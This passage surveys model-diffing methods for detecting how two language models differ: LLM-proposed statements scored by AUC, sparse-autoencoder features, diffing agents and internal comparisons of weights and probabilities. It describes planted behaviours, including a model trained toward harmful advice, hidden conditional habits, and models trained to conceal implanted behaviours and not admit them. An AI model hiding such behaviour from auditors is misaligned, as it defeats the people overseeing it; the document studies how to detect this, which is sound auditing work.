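The share of categories whose statement named the persona is more informative, and it averaged 65%. About 12 statements per run therefore passed the test without naming the persona. They still separated the models well:

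| Statement | AUC in its own category | AUC in other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Names the persona | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Does not name the persona | 0.90 | 0.82 |

So a statement can separate two models with an AUC of 0.90 and still misidentify the difference. According to Pope and colleagues, such statements usually described related but less specific traits. In one of their examples, a prompt about same-sex attraction, the unaltered copy replies that as an AI it has no personal opinions, while the Hindu persona cites the Vedas. The statement "Model 2 speaks as a person with convictions" would separate these answers, but it would also separate many of the other personas from the unaltered copy. The two answers don't clearly contradict each other, so even an accurate statement of the difference may not describe a disagreement.

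Many statements also combine several differences in tone, content and opinion, and the AUC doesn't show which of them produced the score. If the statement is that model B recommends keeping a coin and writes longer paragraphs, paragraph length alone might explain a high AUC. An investigator should split such a statement and test each part.

The 65% is approximate because people disagree about what counts as naming a persona. Two of the researchers labeled 60 statements and agreed with each other on 77%. The judge agreed with one of them on 83% and with the other on 77%.

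Results also varied widely between personas. The statements named a wish to influence the world in 88% of categories, atheism in 48%, opposition to immigration in 38% and opposition to LGBTQ rights in only 10%. Pope and colleagues' explanation is that the model probably resisted playing some personas, so there was little to find, and that others, such as atheism, came out only when the prompt touched on the subject.

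The best prompts would have been hard to guess. Statements about wanting a large following revealed 95% of the other personas, but statements of conservative political views revealed only 41%. The persona opposed to LGBTQ rights was the hardest to find, yet prompts about that opposition revealed the others 87% of the time.

This was a fairly easy test because an instruction to play a persona can affect almost every answer. Differences between two real models may be weaker or limited to a few topics.

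### Three altered models

Pope and colleagues also applied the method to the three altered models described earlier: Llama 3.1 8B trained on another model's reasoning, Llama 3 8B with ten edited facts, and Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter. They used three sets of prompts. Persona contains statements about personality and values, BOLD contains the openings of Wikipedia sentences, and TruthfulQA contains questions about misconceptions. The counts are averages over three runs:

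| Change to the model | Prompts | Statements tested | Statements that passed | Average AUC of those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Persona | 135 | 108 | 0.740 |
| Reasoning | BOLD | 50 | 25.3 | 0.703 |
| Reasoning | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.707 |
| Edited facts | Persona | 135 | 41.0 | 0.626 |
| Edited facts | BOLD | 50 | 37.3 | 0.709 |
| Edited facts | TruthfulQA | 15 | 12.7 | 0.705 |
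| Forgetting | Persona | 135 | 0 | – |
| Forgetting | BOLD | 50 | 10.0 | 0.588 |
| Forgetting | TruthfulQA | 15 | 0.67 | 0.578 |

(The running text of the paper swaps the BOLD and TruthfulQA counts for the reasoning model.)

Which model seems to have changed more depends on the prompts. On Persona, 80% of the statements about the reasoning model passed, compared with 30% for the model with edited facts. On BOLD, 51% passed for the reasoning model and 75% for the edited model. Part of this reversal arises because the researchers collected 200 ratings per statement for the edited model and only 120 for the reasoning model. The average AUCs on BOLD are almost equal. The percentage of statements that pass is therefore a poor measure of how much two models differ.

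The statements about the edited model show why open-ended comparison is useful. One of the ten edits gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the place where Abel Seyler was living when he died. Afterwards the model repeatedly mentioned Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in answers about other things, and it described entertainers as political exiles or prisoners. The statement about entertainers had an AUC of 0.877 in its own cluster and 0.555 in the others, so the effect was strong but local. In a conventional test, the model's probability of beginning its answer with "Yes" changed by only about 0.015 on average across the 135 Persona categories.

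Similarly, the reasoning model's agreement with narcissistic statements hardly changed (0.04), but it began to analyse them step by step, whereas the original model mostly endorsed or rejected them bluntly. The statement describing this difference had an AUC of 0.90.

No statement passed for the forgetful model on the Persona prompts. Pope and colleagues take this as a sign that the method doesn't produce false differences. That is probably right for broad effects, since the average AUC over all 135 statements was 0.50, but the result is weaker evidence that no single category changed. With 400 ratings per statement, a single real difference among the 135 needs a measured AUC of about 0.598 to pass, and the differences that passed on BOLD averaged 0.588. If one Persona category had a true AUC of 0.588, the method would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting it.

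Whether statements about weak differences pass also depends on which model rates them. When the researchers replaced Qwen with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the average number of passing statements for the edited model fell from 29.3 to 14.0. For the reasoning model, whose changes were larger, the average stayed at about 53. An investigator can repeat the ratings with a second model and treat statements that pass with only one of them as provisional.

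By default, GPT-5's prompt lists the themes that earlier statements covered and includes a request for something new. Without that request, slightly more statements about the reasoning model passed and their AUCs were higher, but they repeated each other more. The default is therefore better for an investigator who wants a wide list of topics, despite its lower scores.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

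Another family of methods doesn't ask a language model to spot the differences. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, had a single "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, process the answers of all the models they wanted to compare. (Nick Jiang, the first author, is not one of the two Jiangs mentioned earlier.)

As the reader processes text, it produces a long list of internal numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that BehaviorBox uses, converts this list into a longer one whose entries, called features, are mostly zero. The autoencoder in this study has 65,536 features. The texts that make a feature positive tend to have something in common, such as mentioning dogs. A language model writes a label for each feature after seeing ten phrases that make it positive and ten that don't.

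The program then counts how many answers from each model activate each feature. If the feature "asks a clarifying question" appears in 30% of model A's answers and 10% of model B's, the difference is 20 percentage points. The features with the largest differences become candidate findings. The set of features resembles an embedding with a label for each dimension. The method needs access to the reader model's activations but not to those of the compared models, so it also works for commercial models.

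Jiang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of texts with known differences: film descriptions of different genres, and answers that one model had written in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the known difference and gave a score of 1 if they described the same thing, 0.5 if they were related and 0 if they were unrelated. The average scores were 0.75 for genre and 0.8 for tone. Some matches were indirect. For an "organized" tone, for example, one top feature was about transitions between questions and answers in educational texts.

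In a comparison with nine other leading models, the method found that xAI's Grok 4 was unusually likely to point out ambiguities. One prompt described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left "the basket". Grok 4's response noted that no basket had been mentioned and gave answers for several possible readings. This matters when looking for disagreement because one model may answer a question while the other disputes its wording.

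Doing the same work with language models alone cost two to eight times as much. The program can reuse each answer's features, so the savings are largest when comparing many models and may be smaller for a single pair.

### Written differences against features

Kempf and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They gave each pair of models 1,000 prompts from WildChat and collected one answer per prompt from each model. In the language-model method, which follows VibeCheck, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers to each prompt. The method replaces the models' names with a placeholder before clustering these descriptions, so that "A is longer" and "B is longer" end up in the same cluster. Gemini then summarises each cluster in one statement, and the method assigns the statement to the model named in most of the cluster's descriptions. It discards the cluster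 if that model is named in less than 65% of them.

For the feature method, Jiang and colleagues had used only the answer, but Kempf and colleagues gave the reader both the prompt and the answer. They point out that "Yes, you should do it" means something very different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?".

They tested the statements from both methods on 500 held-out prompts. For each pair of answers, a judge model decided whether the described behaviour was stronger in one answer, and if so in which. This gives two measures:

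frequency = pairs in which the judge chose an answer / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which it chose the expected model's answer / pairs in which it chose an answer

The first planted difference was in a small Qwen model that other training had given a habit of risky financial advice, which also made it give harmful advice on other subjects. Both methods found this, along with side effects of the training:

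| Statement about the altered Qwen model | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
| Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| States false or invented facts | Language model | 71.3% | 39.1% |
| Presents harmful or counter-intuitive advice as simple or certain | Features | 96.5% | 17.2% |
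| Promotes aggressive or rapid growth, with more use of certain pronouns | Features | 82.4% | 3.4% |

The finding appeared in 17 of the 500 pairs (3.4%), and the judge chose the altered model in all 17. With so few pairs, the true accuracy could be as low as about 84%. But the finding is much more important than the shorter answers, which appeared about 24 times as often.

Jiang and colleagues had ranked findings by a single number that combined both measures. In Kempf and colleagues' terms, it is:

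combined score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

This gives 0.034, 0.730 and 0.167 for the table's first three statements, so harmful advice would rank last, far below short answers. Averaging excess distance over a large cluster has the same weakness. An investigator who sorts findings by accuracy as well as frequency is less likely to overlook the harmful advice.

The two methods were about equally accurate overall, but they described differences at different levels. For the stable and preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method reported that the preview used tables to organise information. The feature method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table in plain text. It also reported more mathematical notation, which the other method picked up only indirectly. Counting confirmed that the preview used more tables, as mentioned earlier,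 and more mathematical notation, with the share of answers containing equations rising from 5.2% to 11.1%.

Both methods did worse on this real pair, two versions of Gemini, than on the altered models. Average accuracy was above 87% for the altered models, but only 63.4% for the language-model method and 72.3% for the feature method on the Gemini pair. Kempf and colleagues suggest that differences between the Gemini versions are subtler or depend more on context. Some individual statements still did well (the one about tables had an accuracy of 96.5%), so it makes sense to report each statement's accuracy as well as the average.

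Another reason for caution is that Gemini 2.5 Flash described the differences, wrote the statements and judged them, so a misreading could go uncorrected at every stage. Counting tables, equations or words avoids this problem, but simple counts can't confirm that an answer's advice is harmful, so a person has to read those answers.

### The assumption that both methods missed

The second planted difference was in a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found this assumption. Both correctly reported that the altered model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself, but the training was not meant to produce those changes.

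Kempf and colleagues then looked for the reason. The training had worked, since the altered model assumed a female user when asked questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?". But another language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to bring out such an assumption. The researchers collected 200 answers to each of those 57 prompts from both models. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the altered and the original model. A search through 19,855 prompts produced 513 with the top rating, and the result was the same.

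The judge was also inconsistent. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge labeled one as assuming a female user and the other as neutral. When a behaviour is this rare, such errors can hide a real difference or create a false one.

The prompts were therefore the main problem, and a better clustering program would not have helped. Even prompts that looked suitable seldom brought out the assumption, which suggests that an investigator should test a few questions before building a large set around them.

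### Agents that choose their own questions

Google DeepMind's question-writing programs, called "diffing agents", are language models that can follow up on a clue in the answers, which a fixed set of prompts can't do. An agent has up to ten turns and can request up to five answers per prompt from each model. The researchers told it to assume that the models are identical until there is strong evidence against it, and to report no difference if none holds up. They ran the agent 50 times for each pair of models, with a different starting prompt each time.

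The findings were often very specific. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and often called them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied names and genders. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons, but Gemini 3 Pro gave them only when the user mentioned self-harm. A general collection of prompts might include too few such requests to show either pattern. The researchers spot-checked the findings but did not test every one on held-out prompts.

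The agents reported few false differences when both models were the same. Google DeepMind expects there would be even fewer if one agent proposed differences and a separate agent checked them. This is sensible because an agent that chooses its next question after seeing promising answers can easily collect evidence in favour of a chance result.

To plant a difference, the researchers gave one copy of a model an odd habit that appeared only under a certain condition, such as replying in French when the prompt had fewer than 30 words or avoiding the letter "e" when the prompt contained quotation marks. Agents earned half a point for correctly describing the habit and half a point for correctly describing the condition. In one run, an agent got full marks for reporting French replies to prompts under about 175 characters. The agents were generally better at finding the habit than the condition.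 This is a limitation for comparing two models by topic, because an investigator needs to know where a difference applies as well as what it is.

Google DeepMind also compared these agents with agents that saw only one model. Agents with one model often noticed obvious habits, such as replying in French, so the researchers switched to subtle ones: about 10% more text, the opposite way of writing formulas, or the opposite indentation in Python code. Agents that saw both models almost always did better. In one test, the altered model changed its indentation when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with two models reported that one model indented with four spaces and the other with two, but it missed the connection with animals. Two spaces are a normal choice in Python, so they looked odd only in comparison with the other model. The agent with one model reported instead that the cats and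 dogs in the model's stories were all called Barnaby.

The agents failed on the same Gemma model that Kempf and colleagues' methods failed on. The agents reported that it gave shorter answers, left out formatting and no longer mentioned being an AI in sensitive situations, but not that it assumed the user was female. Google DeepMind argues that the fault lies with the altered model, because its training had caused other changes that were easier to notice. That is a fair defence of the agents' accuracy, but someone using them to look for hidden assumptions would still have missed this one, even though the agents could have asked a question that might reveal it, such as what to wear to a wedding. One remedy would be to tell the agents which differences are already known and have them keep looking, much as Pope and colleagues ask GPT-5 for new themes.

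### Rare behaviour and the choice of questions

The same two models can look nearly identical or clearly different depending on the questions. The changes in the forgetful model showed up mainly on BOLD, although none of the statements that passed there mentioned Harry Potter. The questions therefore don't always need to be about the exact thing that changed, but some need to be close enough to it for the answers to be affected.

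Rare behaviour is hard to find because a method usually needs several examples to detect a pattern. If a behaviour appears in one answer in 1,000, there is a 63% chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 answers. But if the method needs five examples to form a cluster, the chance of getting that many is only 0.4%. With 5,000 answers, it rises to 56%. In the Gemma test, the 57 most suitable prompts would have produced at most about four answers that assumed a female user, and a similar number from the original model.

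Asking better questions usually takes less work than asking more. If the behaviour appears in 5% of answers to questions about clothes and travel, 100 such questions will produce five examples on average, but the investigator first has to suspect something about those topics. A broad collection of questions is better for finding unsuspected differences, provided that they are common, and a targeted one is better for checking a suspicion. Diffing agents fall in between, but they also depend on their starting prompts. Google DeepMind expected conditions to be harder to find if they applied to few or none of the 50 starting prompts. In one run where the condition was a spelling error, which none of those prompts contained, the agent missed both the condition and the habit.

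Collecting several answers to each question helps detect behaviour that appears only sometimes. Kempf and colleagues' main comparison used one answer per prompt, so a behaviour that appears in 10% of answers to a question had a 90% chance of being missed on that question. With ten answers, the chance falls to 35%. Repeating a question doesn't help if the question never brings out the behaviour.

### What access to the inside of a model could add

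A model can change in ways that rarely show in its answers. Suppose training raises the probability that the next word is "she" from 0.1% to 1%. In 100 answers, "she" would appear at that point about once, which is little evidence of a change, but the probabilities for a single answer would show the tenfold increase. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses such shifts to find out what a model's later training was for, and reports that they can be visible even in text unrelated to the trained behaviour.

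Comparing probabilities doesn't guarantee an interesting finding, though. Kempf and colleagues looked for the points in an answer where the two Gemini versions' next-token probabilities differed most, then generated 20 continuations from each version at those points. Most of the differences were in formatting, such as whether a formula began with one dollar sign or two.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two methods on 56 models with 14 kinds of implanted behaviour. All the models had been trained not to admit to their behaviour. One method uses the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and finds the main direction in which training changed them. It did much better than earlier methods on models whose behaviour came from training on invented documents, but hardly better than the baseline on models trained on sample conversations. The other method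 exaggerates the differences between two models' word probabilities, so that words normally too unlikely to appear show up in the text, and it performed about as well as the first. The benefit of access to a model's internals may depend on how the model acquired its behaviour, which an outside investigator usually doesn't know.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether a system that turns a model's internal activations into sentences can describe what changed between a model and its retrained version. The paper argues that such a description can be trusted only if the translation is compositional, meaning roughly that parts of the activations correspond to parts of the sentence.

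Internal comparisons also produce false findings. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), retraining can change how a model represents a feature without removing it, and current methods may then report that only one of the two models has the feature. An internal difference is best used to choose what to ask the models. For example, if a comparison of activations suggests that one model assumes a female user, the investigator can ask both models 100 questions about clothes, travel and health and check whether the answers differ.
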